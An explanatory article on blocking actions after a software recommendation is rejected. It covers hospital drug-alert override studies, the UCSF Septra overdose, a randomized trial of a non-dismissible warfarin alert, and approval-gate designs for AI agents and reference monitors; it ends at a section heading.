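# Blocking the action after a software recommendation is rejected, in clinical and other safety-critical systems

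## The difference between overriding an alert, rejecting a recommendation and blocking an action

Hospitals use software that proposes doses, diagnoses, findings on scans and orders for tests. Software that gives clinicians warnings, information or recommendations about a particular patient is usually called clinical decision support (CDS). Comparable software runs in aircraft, where it may move a control surface, and in machines that deliver radiation or drugs. Most of these systems rely on a person to review the output and accept or refuse it.

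Here, a recommendation is a software output that proposes a finding, a decision or an action to a person or another system. The downstream action is what happens because of the recommendation, such as a pharmacy handing over a drug or a pump delivering a dose. Separate computers often handle the two, so a doctor can reject a recommendation on one screen while the action goes ahead somewhere else. Whether the rejection stops the action depends on how engineers connected the two.

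### Who proposes, who objects, and what silence does

A doctor who "overrode the computer" may have done either of two opposite things.

In an alert override, a person proposes an action, the software warns against it, and the person goes ahead. For example, a clinician orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy, sees a warning, and clicks through it. If she never answers the warning, the usual pop-up window leaves her order unsent, while a banner at the edge of the screen has no effect on it. A warning is a soft stop if she can dismiss it, sometimes after typing a reason, and a hard stop if she cannot dismiss it alone at the screen.

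Or the software may have proposed the penicillin and she refused it. That is a rejection, in which the software proposes an action and the person objects because she doesn't want it to happen. Not responding has no natural meaning here, so the designer has to choose whether an unanswered proposal goes ahead or lapses.

Unlike an alert or a recommendation, an interlock makes an action impossible while a stated condition is unmet, regardless of who proposed the action or what anyone decides. A microwave oven, for example, will not heat while its door is open, however often the cook presses the button.

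Confusing overrides, rejections and blocks leads to bad inferences from data. A hospital's override rate for drug alerts shows how often doctors went ahead with their own orders despite a warning, but not how often they reject the software's recommendations or whether the rejected actions were then carried out.

Aviation has standard terms for whether automation may act when the pilot says nothing. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, while under management by exception it can start an action on its own and the pilot has to step in to stop it. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and the pilots most often gave control as their reason. Their preference moved toward exception when time pressure and workload were high and the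 task was less critical. That shift is a little worrying because a busy person is also less likely to object. The survey collected preferences and recollections (78.2% of the pilots recalled that automation had surprised them), so it does not show which strategy is safer.

### One insulin dose in three designs

In an invented example, a hospital patient gets 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so too little leaves it high, and too much can lower it enough to cause seizures or death. At 6 p.m., a program reads the day's measurements and recommends 28 units for the 9 p.m. injection. These numbers are illustrative and are not clinical guidance.

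In the simplest design, the program only displays "28 units suggested" on a screen. If the doctor agrees, she types a new order. If she disagrees, ignores the panel, or never sees it because the network dropped the message, the nurse gives the 20 units already ordered. Rejection works without a blocking mechanism because the program cannot change the dose. The doctor may still copy the suggested number with too little checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

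Now suppose the program writes a complete order for 28 units and puts it in a queue, where it cannot take effect until the doctor approves it. This is a held action. Her approval sends the order to the nurse's list, and her rejection deletes it. If she has done neither by 9 p.m., the order stays in the queue and the nurse gives 20 units. The patient also gets 20 units if the network loses her decision, which is what she wanted if she rejected the order but not if she approved it.

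The last design adds a fixed limit. The pharmacy has set a ceiling of 25 units for an evening dose on this ward, and the program that releases orders checks each one against it. The doctor approves 28 units, but the program blocks the order because it exceeds the ceiling. If the proposal had been 24 units, her approval would have released it.

| What happens | Advice on a screen | Order held for approval | Held order with a 25-unit limit |
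|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves 28 units | No change until she writes her own order | Patient gets 28 | Blocked; patient gets 20 |
| Doctor rejects | Patient gets 20 | Order deleted; patient gets 20 | Order deleted; patient gets 20 |
| Nobody answers | Patient gets 20 | Order stays held; patient gets 20 | Order stays held; patient gets 20 |
| A message goes missing | Doctor never sees the advice; patient gets 20 | Order stays held, whichever answer the network lost | Same, and a failed limit check also blocks |

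The held order in the table goes out only after approval. If it instead went out at 9 p.m. unless the doctor had rejected it, the screen and buttons could look exactly the same, but 28 units would be delivered if the doctor did nothing or if the network lost the rejection. Blocking the action would then depend on the rejection getting through, whereas a system that waits for approval does not act until the approval arrives.

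Designers of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as sending messages or changing records, use the same kind of hold and must also decide what happens when nobody responds. *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling such agents, treats an expired waiting time as a rejection. *Faramesh* (2026) allows three answers to a proposed action (permit, defer, deny) and lets the action run only on "permit", so the action does not run if there is no answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lets the system ask again, abort, or proceed with a "safe default" when the user does not respond. With the last option, somebody still has to decide whether the safe default for the insulin order is 20 units or 28.

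### Enforcing a rejection and limiting the reviewer

Every case of this kind raises the questions of whether a rejection must stop the action and whether some actions must stay blocked even when the reviewer approves them.

Enforcing a rejection and setting a dose ceiling need different justifications, even though the same software can do both. A system that enforces a rejection carries out a decision already made by someone with the authority to make it, so its designer doesn't need to judge how much insulin is right. A ceiling takes authority away from the reviewer. Whoever sets it at 25 units is claiming that, above that dose, a rule made in advance will do better than the doctor at the bedside. That claim needs evidence about how reviewers err and how often exceptional patients need more.

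A dose ceiling and an enforced rejection cannot replace each other. If the program proposes raising a dose from 20 units to 24 and the doctor refuses, only enforcing her rejection keeps the dose at 20, because 24 is below the ceiling. If she misreads the screen and approves 280 units, there is no rejection to enforce, so the ceiling has to block the dose.

Designs for AI agents often apply fixed rules before human review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence in which deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules approve low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, likewise defines a class of forbidden actions, such as deleting a company's live database, that the system blocks whatever the context. Applying the rules first saves the doctor from having to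 read a proposal for 280 units. But if she can edit the order while it is pending, she may change 28 to 280 after the check has run. A limit on what reaches the patient therefore has to apply to the final order, at release.

A ceiling that the doctor can dismiss is a soft stop. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a founding paper of computer security, notes in a footnote that mechanisms users can deliberately bypass are often essential for reducing accidents but have little value against someone who intends to bypass them. A dismissible ceiling may well catch an accidental entry, but it will not stop a doctor who is confident and wrong.

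### When prevention is technically possible

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a short proof of when a gate can guarantee that no unacceptable action happens. The paper concerns AI agents, but the argument is general. Let *u* be the sequence of effects that have already happened and *x* the effect now waiting. Let *L* be the set of acceptable sequences, chosen so that every beginning of an acceptable sequence is itself acceptable. The gate has to decide whether *u* followed by *x*, written *ux*, belongs to *L*. Ferrando assumes that:

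- every effect passes through the gate;
- the gate handles effects one at a time, so that it checks each against the true history;
- it rejects every *x* for which *ux* falls outside *L*;
- a rejection or a fault really does block release.

The rest follows by induction. The empty sequence is acceptable. If *u* is acceptable, blocking *x* leaves it unchanged. Since *x* is released only if it passes the test, *ux* is also acceptable whenever *x* is released.

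The history matters because twenty units may be the right dose at 9 p.m. but dangerous at 10 p.m. if the nurse has already given the first dose. If two orders arrive together and the system checks each against a record that lacks the other, both can pass.

All the difficulty lies in making the assumptions true on a real ward. Four practical conditions follow from them.

**The action is still held when the decision arrives.** This condition easily fails because software tends to keep working while it waits. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that if an agent continues during the review, a rejection may come after dependent effects have occurred. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets the agent work on other tasks while one operation waits for approval, so that a single risky step does not stop the whole session. That is reasonable as long as the other tasks do not assume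 what the decision will be. For example, the insulin program must not cancel the patient's extra mealtime doses on the assumption that 28 units will be approved.

A system blocks an action only if every route to that action passes through the enforcement point, where the system physically or logically allows or stops it. On a ward, the dose can change through the electronic order, a telephone call, a standing instruction or the keypad of a pump, and a check on the electronic order governs only the first of these. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what the system can do next. Her own approval queue turned out to be partly advisory because, when components were missing, scripts could bypass the step that should have waited for a person. She presents this as a single case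 and does not claim a failure rate.

A fail-closed design blocks the action when a fault occurs, a message is lost or an answer is missing, while a fail-open design lets the action through. Jarmak describes a check that failed open. It was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the bug, but it stopped enforcing anything when a program it depended on was missing. Saltzer and Schroeder make the classic argument for failing closed in their paper's passage on "fail-safe defaults", which the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) reprints. They argue that a system should deny access by default and list the conditions that permit it, because a mistake then tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly.

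That argument comes from protecting files, where refusing access rarely hurts anyone immediately. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* disputes that denial is still a sufficient default for cars, aircraft and other physical systems. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates a fail-safe default with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but still lets people leave in an emergency. In the insulin example, a fault must not stop all insulin, because a patient who cannot make insulin becomes dangerously ill without it. The increase should fail closed while the old dose of 20 units continues, though this is safe only if 20 units still suits the patient. A specification for blocking an action must therefore also state what the patient gets instead.

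**The rejection stays in force and covers retries and copies.** Suppose the doctor rejects 28 units at 6:30 p.m. and the program recalculates at 7 and proposes 28 again, or 27. If the system treats this as a new recommendation, the night doctor may approve it without knowing that a colleague rejected the earlier one. *agent-risk* (2026) shows that retries can also change the result when people evaluate a safeguard. It used a log of 7,200 task runs, in which nothing had been blocked, to examine two gates that refuse a risky step but let the AI agent try again. Under a rule fixed in advance, a gate passed only if statistical bounds put harm at no more than 0.25 and task success at no less than 0.37. In live runs, one gate passed and the other failed. An analysis that counted every refusal as a final stop would have approved the gate that failed.

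A rejection can also persist too long. If the patient's blood sugar climbs overnight, a permanent ban on increasing insulin would do harm. Ferrando distinguishes a monitor that stays in violation after one bad request, and so blocks all later ones, from a gate that evaluates the current request while keeping the relevant history. He also warns against clearing the monitor's memory after each rejection, since that can erase approvals and revocations that still matter. For insulin, somebody has to define how long a rejection lasts and how similar a new proposal must be for it to apply.

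An approval should also apply only to the case it was given for. In one of Ferrando's scripted tests, an agent needed approval for the particular incident it was reporting on. With the incident label in place, the gates blocked all six unsafe reports and released both safe ones. When he removed the label, an approval for a different incident allowed one unsafe report through. The test is tiny and artificial, but a similar fault on a ward could let an approval for the patient in bed 4 release an order for the patient in bed 5.

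A related problem is that the proposed action, or the conditions for allowing it, can change before it runs, and two of the agent designs each address one of these changes. *Agent-First Tool API* stores the exact proposal and runs that version after approval, so the dose cannot change from 28 to 30 in between. *Right to History* runs the approved action through its checks again, because permissions may have changed during the wait. A hospital would want both, so that the order matches what the doctor saw and is not sent if the patient has since stopped eating.

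### The reference monitor

Much of this goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and James Anderson's panel worried that a legitimate user could write a program to take over the machine. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

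Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two.

He then applied them to a real system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of that system ran with the memory check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

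The requirements carry over to a hospital fairly directly. "Always invoked" means that every route passes through the enforcement point. "Tamper-proof" means, among other things, that the program proposing 28 units cannot mark its own order as approved. Ferrando likewise does not accept a model's statement that an action is approved as evidence of approval. "Small enough" favors a plain comparison of the dose with a number at the moment of release over a check buried inside a large records system. Anderson's remarks on testing also apply. A team that tries to break in can find flaws, but if it finds none, the system may still be insecure. Similarly, even if a hundred rejected orders stayed rejected, there may still be a route around the enforcement point.

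The analogy has two limits. First, Anderson was defending against an intelligent adversary, while the problems on a ward are mostly haste, slips and broken connections, so some hospital checks can fall short of his standard and still be useful. Second, a reference monitor enforces a list that someone else has written. The list may contain the doctor's rejection or the pharmacy's ceiling, and the monitor will enforce that ceiling whether or not it is sensible.

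### After the action has left

A gate cannot prevent an effect that has already occurred. Ferrando acknowledges this limit on his own proof, noting that a verdict that arrives after an action is dispatched can support a later response but cannot prevent that action. Errico similarly argues for checking agents' actions before they run, because database changes, payments and data leaks are often permanent.

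Once an action has taken effect, the remaining options are to reverse it or compensate for it. Reversal restores the earlier state, as when an administrator recovers a deleted file from a backup. Compensation adds a new action to offset the old one. People often mistake compensation for reversal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, lists sending an email among the recoverable actions that an agent may take at once, with the user notified and able to undo it. But a mail program can offer a few seconds to undo only if it delays sending the message. After delivery, the user can send a correction, but the recipient may have already read the original.

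An action can also leave one system's control well before it affects anybody. When a hospital sends an order to an outside pharmacy, the pharmacy holds its own copy, which remains active even if the hospital deletes the original. To cancel the order, the hospital has to send a second message, and the pharmacy's system has to receive it, match it to the right order and act on it before the drug is dispensed. Pharmacies sometimes dispense prescriptions that the prescriber has already cancelled. To prevent this, the block has to be enforced at the pharmacy.

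If a pump is infusing insulin slowly, a late rejection can still stop the rest of the dose, provided the stop command reaches the pump. The evening injection delivers the whole dose at once. After the nurse has given the 28 units, staff can measure the patient's blood sugar through the night and give glucose if it falls, but they cannot remove the insulin.

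## What studies of overridden drug alerts measure

Ordering software can log every drug alert, so hospitals can easily count how often clinicians see a warning and go ahead anyway. They have counted millions of these overrides, and many hospitals report that clinicians override more than 90% of alerts. Whether these figures show that people cannot be trusted to review what software tells them depends on how the alerts work and what the logs contain.

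### From the order to the log entry

A doctor who orders a drug electronically picks it from a list and enters the dose, route and duration. The software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of drug rules, and shows an alert if a rule matches. The rule may concern an allergy, an interaction with another drug, a duplicate prescription or an unusual dose.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how allergy alerts usually work at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. An alert pauses the order until the doctor either accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason from a menu. The log records the doctor's choice and any reason given. The rules are broad. An alert fires if the patient has a recorded allergy to the ordered drug, to another drug in the same class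 (such as morphine when the doctor orders codeine), or to a drug in a loosely related group. For example, a recorded allergy to the antibiotic Bactrim triggers an alert when the doctor orders furosemide, which removes excess fluid.

The reason field often contains little information about why doctors override alerts. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined two hospitals in Riyadh where every alert was a soft stop and the system asked for a reason after each override. The entry was "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override", which only restates what happened, for another 43.3%. Doctors typed their own explanation for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and about two thirds of those entries were gibberish such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

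Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert and select a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. According to a summary on PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, one study found 177 distinct override reasons in the menus for drug-interaction alerts, many of them unrelated to drug interactions.

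Some systems do not record a doctor's response to a warning. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied a hospital in Seoul where warnings appear as text beneath the order and never interrupt the doctor. They inferred an override whenever the order went through without the relevant change. The overrides they counted therefore include both doctors who read the warning and disagreed and doctors who never noticed it.

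### Override rates from 37% to 99%

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies published up to early 2019. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Researchers who judged the overrides afterwards considered between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The appropriate share was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. These ranges are too wide for any single figure to represent the override rate or how often overriding is a mistake. The review's table gives an appropriateness figure for only 15 of the 23 studies.

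Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 allergy alerts during 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. The alerts concerned 9,111 patients, an average of about 11 each, so many of the overrides were repeated responses to similar alerts for the same patient. More than half of the alerts were for opioids.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, published in October 2025, reports a much lower override rate. These alerts fire when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers, including ibuprofen. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, where doctors treat long-term joint disease.

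| Kind of alert | Setting and period | Alerts | Overridden | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drug alerts, each needing an answer | Two hospitals in Riyadh, 2015–2017 | 4,446,730 | 95.2% | Alsaidan and colleagues |
| Drug alerts shown as text, no answer needed | One hospital in Seoul, 2016–2017 | 2,706,395 | 61.9% | Cha and colleagues |
| Drug allergies | One hospital in Alabama, 2023 | 101,492 | 98.9% | Masud and colleagues |
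| Painkillers and the patient's genes | Several specialties, 2020–2024 | 2,361 | 37% | *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* |

The studies differ in the kind of alert, the screen design and the definition of an override, so comparing them can't show that clinicians in Alabama are less careful than those in Seoul, or that overriding has become more common.

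### Why an override rate is not an error rate

Two doctors can both override 90% of their alerts even though only one of them ignores warnings of real danger. If each receives 1,000 alerts, of which 100 warn of a real danger, one doctor might heed exactly those 100 and override the other 900. The other might click through nine alerts in ten without reading them, and so override 90 of the 100 warnings of real danger along with 810 of the rest.

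More generally, let *p* be the share of alerts that are warranted, *m* the share of warranted alerts that clinicians override, and *f* the share of unwarranted alerts that they override. Then

override rate = *pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The log gives only the total. The mistakes are in *pm*, and when most alerts are unwarranted, the second term can swamp it.

To assess separately whether an alert fired correctly and whether the doctor was right to override it, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to review patients' records for a sample of overrides. In Riyadh, two pharmacists assessed 307 overridden alerts and found that 80% had fired as their rules specified and that doctors had been right to override 79%. Both can be true of the same alert, as when a rule correctly detects that a patient has two prescriptions for one drug but the doctor has a good reason for both. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical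 assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) made the same distinction at Erlangen University Hospital, separately assessing whether an alert's content was appropriate and whether it was relevant to the patient.

The 79% average comes from a sample that doesn't match the actual mix of alerts. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up about 80% of all alerts in Riyadh but only 37 of the 307 in the sample, because the researchers drew similar numbers from most alert types. Weighting the results by how often doctors overrode each type would put the share of appropriate overrides closer to 87%, though that estimate depends heavily on the 37 duplicates. Neither average shows how poor the results were for allergy alerts. The pharmacists approved of only 62% of the overrides for established drug allergies and 43% for newly recorded ones. Allergy alerts were fewer than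 1% of the total, so the weighted average would barely change even if doctors were wrong to override every one.

Reviewers tend to agree with each other. Poly and colleagues report agreement scores (kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) between 0.79 and 0.97. These scores measure how consistently the reviewers applied their criteria, not whether the criteria pick out the overrides that hurt people. A reviewer using such criteria could accept "will monitor as recommended" as a reason for overriding a dose alert even if the patient was later harmed.

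Only 5 of the 23 studies in the review assessed adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a drug. All five reported more of them after inappropriate overrides. That is a good reason to take inappropriate overrides seriously, but the studies were observational, and the sickest patients may both need riskier prescriptions and suffer more injuries. Another study, summarized by PSNet, examined antibiotic dosing errors and found that in many cases the overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms.

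An override also doesn't prove that the patient received the drug, since a pharmacist may still stop the order. Researchers have to check the administration record. Even then, it can be hard to say what caused an injury. In the PSNet interview *New Insights Safety and Health IT*, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a doctor who misses an important alert after 57 others that day. Wachter would attribute the resulting harm to the technology, but he doubts that everyone would.

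### Alert fatigue and bad alerts

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer last reviewed in 2024, defines this as busy workers becoming desensitized to safety alerts and therefore ignoring or mishandling them. For hospital inpatients in Riyadh, the software generated 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered. A doctor who wanted 9 milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and each combination could trigger several duplicate warnings.

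A rival explanation is that clinicians are correctly ignoring bad alerts. The primer itself describes the vast majority of alerts from ordering systems as clinically inconsequential and says clinicians should usually ignore them.

The Alabama data support the rival explanation at first. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the very drug to which the patient had a recorded allergy. In 70% of cases the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts safely. (A record that a nurse gave the drug isn't proof that the patient tolerated it, so this is an upper estimate that somebody should test before switching anything off.)

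Doctors overrode allergy alerts at almost the same rate whether or not the alert deserved more attention. If they had been picking out the irrelevant alerts, the rate should have been lower for the ones that mattered more. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. For allergies with potentially life-threatening reactions the rate was 98.5%, against 98.9% for milder ones. Some of the differences were statistically significant because the numbers were so large, but 0.4 percentage points is tiny in practice. Nearly all of the remaining alerts may have been irrelevant too, for reasons the researchers did not measure. The more natural reading is that many doctors had stopped distinguishing between allergy alerts. Masud and colleagues raise the same possibility, which they call "automatism".

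By contrast, clinicians probably read the painkiller alerts before responding to them. They overrode 60% of these alerts when the patient had taken a drug of this type before. Subtracting those cases from the totals leaves 37 overrides among 949 alerts for all other patients, or about 4%. Clinicians also overrode 30% of alerts for patients whose genes slowed the drug's breakdown most, compared with 39% for those with a milder effect. Prior use may partly reflect the specialty or the severity of the patient's pain, so the gap between 60% and 4% doesn't prove that clinicians weighed each warning.

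Changes in override rates over time are harder to interpret. In Seoul, Cha and colleagues found that overrides began to rise after about 12 months, and the average rate was about 5 percentage points higher in the next six months than in the first year. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts, as would be expected from alert fatigue. But doctors who had seen the same useless warning for a year had also had time to learn that it was useless. The researchers had no recorded reasons for the overrides and did not assess whether they were appropriate, so their data cannot separate the effects of fatigue and learning.

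Some alerts are broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, from August 2025, describes one that told staff to verify a patient's home medications on admission to hospital, but fired when doctors opened the process before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another interrupted people who had opened the record from an outpatient clinic. Even an attentive clinician would be right to override these alerts. Hospital settings also matter for other equipment. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, from September 2026, found markedly different alert and override rates among hospitals that used their pumps' drug-limit software to a similar extent.

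The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably right for most hospitals. Clinicians who see many bad alerts get used to ignoring them, and then ignore good ones too. Both explanations are reasons to remove bad alerts, but they imply different responses to the warnings that remain. Clinicians who have been judging each alert on its merits will read a good warning today, while those who ignore alerts out of habit may miss even an excellent one until the bad ones have been gone for some time. Removing bad alerts has been slow partly because, according to the PSNet primer, software developers fear liability if a patient is harmed after they delete a warning. Hospitals can instead make selected alerts impossible to dismiss, which one randomized trial tested with mixed results.

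### Rejected proposals are missing from the data

In these studies, a doctor who overrides an alert rejects a warning about her own order, not an action that the software proposed. Poly and colleagues do at one point explain overriding as "reject the alerts", but the alerts are warnings of this kind.

A study of rejected recommendations would start with actions the software proposed, such as a new dose. It would count how many the doctor refused, then search pharmacy and nursing records to see whether any patient received a refused dose. An alert log doesn't record the proposed actions or whether they were carried out.

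Accepted alerts are no substitute for cases in which an order was blocked. When a doctor heeds a warning and cancels an order before submitting it, there may be nothing left to block.

### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, after a doctor dismissed an alert, staff at UCSF's children's hospital gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of the one he was due that evening. Accounts give the number as either 38.5, the amount in the order, or 39. The boy, who had a rare genetic disease, was there for a routine colonoscopy. He became anxious and confused, felt numb all over, and then had a major seizure, but he recovered. Robert Wachter centered his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case, and he summarizes it in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015).

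According to Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, the error began when a pharmacist told the resident, a doctor in training, to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams. She typed 160, meaning the total, but the software kept the unit from the earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and multiplied 160 by the boy's weight. One tablet held 160 milligrams, so the order called for as many tablets as he weighed in kilograms, which implies a weight of about 38.5 kilograms.

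The software warned the resident that the dose was far too high, but she overrode the alert. ALiEM's *Book Club Digital Doctor*, a discussion on an emergency-medicine education site, suggests this was probably because most of the alerts she had seen before were unnecessary. The PSNet primer adds that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". If so, she had picked up alert fatigue from her colleagues as well as developing it herself.

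The hospital's system also required a pharmacist to cross-check the prescription, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). The pharmacist's objection to the first order was close to a successful rejection, because that order did not go ahead as written. The replacement order contained the overdose, and it also passed through the pharmacy.

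From there the order went to a dispensing robot. When UCSF introduced its robots, it announced that they had prepared 350,000 doses without an error (UCSF, 2011). If an error means a package that doesn't match the order, the robot made none in this case either, because it counted out the number of tablets ordered. The pseudonymous physician Skeptical Scalpel (2015) points out in *The downsides of automating health care* that a pharmacist doing the same job might have wondered why one boy needed so many.

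*When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (The World, 2016) recounts that a boy's dose seemed like a lot to a nurse on an unfamiliar ward. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the barcode on the first tablet. The system confirmed that the intended dose was 39 tablets. She considered whether the boy might be in a research program, and gave him the tablets.

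| Step | What it could compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dose alert | The order with a normal dose | Detected the overdose; the resident dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's review | The order with professional knowledge and the record | Led to a change in the first order; the replacement passed |
| Dispensing robot | The tablets with the order | Supplied what the order called for |
| Barcode scan | The tablet and amount with the order | Confirmed the wrong dose |
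| Nurse's own judgment | The tablets in front of her with a usual dose | She doubted it, then accepted the scan |

The robot and the barcode scanner could catch a wrong drug or a miscounted dose, but not a wrong order, because they checked everything against the order. A second scanner or a more accurate robot would not have helped. The scan may even have made things worse, because the nurse wanted to know whether the dose was sensible, and the scan showed only whether it matched the order. Her trust in the scan looks like automation bias, although a single case seen in hindsight is weak evidence of how people generally behave.

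Making rejections binding would not have saved the boy, because nobody rejected the final order. The resident approved it, and the nurse doubted it but did not refuse it. A dose limit might have stopped it, if the limit had applied to the corrected order and the resident could not have waived it alone. The robot was one place to enforce such a limit, because it handled the order after the last edit and before any tablets reached the ward.

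Hospitals can also fix the entry screen that produces the error. PSNet's *Finding Fault Default Alert* describes a resident who prescribed 500 milligrams of the epilepsy drug phenytoin three times a day, far above the normal dose, and overrode the alert. A community pharmacy did not question the prescription, and the patient suffered temporary poisoning. The ordering screen had defaulted to "three times a day" for phenytoin, and the hospital later changed the default to once a day.

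## The trial of a drug alert that doctors could not dismiss

In August 2006, two Philadelphia hospitals changed their ordering software so that about half of their residents and nurse practitioners could no longer click through a warning about two drugs that are dangerous together. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested the change in a randomized trial and published the results in 2010. The block changed many more orders than the usual phone call from a pharmacist did. It also delayed drugs that four patients needed, and the university's ethics board ended the trial early.

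### A dangerous combination that some patients need

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, sold as Bactrim and Septra, is the antibiotic involved in the UCSF overdose. It strengthens warfarin's effect, mainly by slowing warfarin's breakdown in the liver, so a patient on a previously safe dose of warfarin can bleed severely, sometimes in the brain. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this is one of the very few drug interactions that have proved to matter, so the block tested in the trial enforced a well-founded warning.

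Some patients need both drugs anyway. For example, people with HIV may take the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, and may also need warfarin for a clot. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year received both drugs at the two hospitals.

According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, three actions triggered the block: ordering the antibiotic for a patient with an active warfarin order, ordering warfarin for a patient already taking the antibiotic, and ordering both at once. The clinician then saw a pop-up message that the software could not process the order. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces the message, which described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. In that case, a clinician ordering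 the antibiotic had to telephone the hospital pharmacy. A clinician ordering warfarin was told to stop the antibiotic first. The message included no instructions for a patient who needed to start warfarin and stay on the antibiotic.

Clinicians could also proceed with the order on screen, without a pharmacist, by entering prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic. This exception made the alert only "nearly" a hard stop. Clinicians used the exception for seven alerts.

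### What the block changed

The analysis included 1,971 of the 1,981 eligible clinicians, nearly all of them residents. The researchers gave each clinician a random number, sorted the list by number and assigned the first half to the block. For the other half, the hospitals kept their existing practice of having a pharmacist telephone anyone who ordered the two drugs together. Since the block depended on who was ordering, a blocked resident could in principle have asked a colleague in the other group to enter the order.

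The participants wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other. The analysis covered 194 alerts in the block group (55 clinicians, 52 patients) and 148 orders in the comparison group that would have triggered an alert (45 clinicians, 44 patients). After 111 of the 194 alerts (57.2%), clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 20 of the 148 comparison orders (13.5%).

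Strom and Schinnar state that clinicians facing the block were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, after adjusting for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person. That figure is a reduction in the odds of reordering, which overstates the reduction in likelihood when an event is common. The odds were 128 to 20 in the comparison group and 83 to 111 with the block, a reduction of about 88%. The proportion of alerts followed by a reorder was 86.5% in the comparison group and 42.8% with the block, a reduction of about half.

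The block worked best in the first three months. Its effect then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have learned the quickest way to get past the alert.

### What the ten-minute measure counted

The researchers chose 10 minutes as a reasonable time for a clinician to react to the alert. But they would have counted a desired response whether the clinician decided against the drug, meant to call the pharmacy and forgot, or called after 15 minutes. A three-day delay in necessary treatment would also have counted.

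The measure could also count good decisions as failures. In the block group, 78 of the 83 reorders were for warfarin. Under the window's instructions, clinicians could order warfarin if they stopped the antibiotic, so some of these reorders may have come from clinicians who had done so.

The pop-up also reached doctors faster than the telephone calls did. It appeared immediately, whereas a pharmacist had to notice the order and reach the doctor. If a call eleven minutes after the order led the doctor to cancel the drug, the cancellation was probably too late to count. Part of the gap between 57.2% and 13.5% may therefore reflect how quickly the warning arrived.

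The measure also did not include bleeding, the injury the block was meant to prevent. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that they do not know whether the reduction in combined prescriptions outweighed the delays. To find out, somebody would have to examine the records of patients who received both drugs.

### Four delayed treatments

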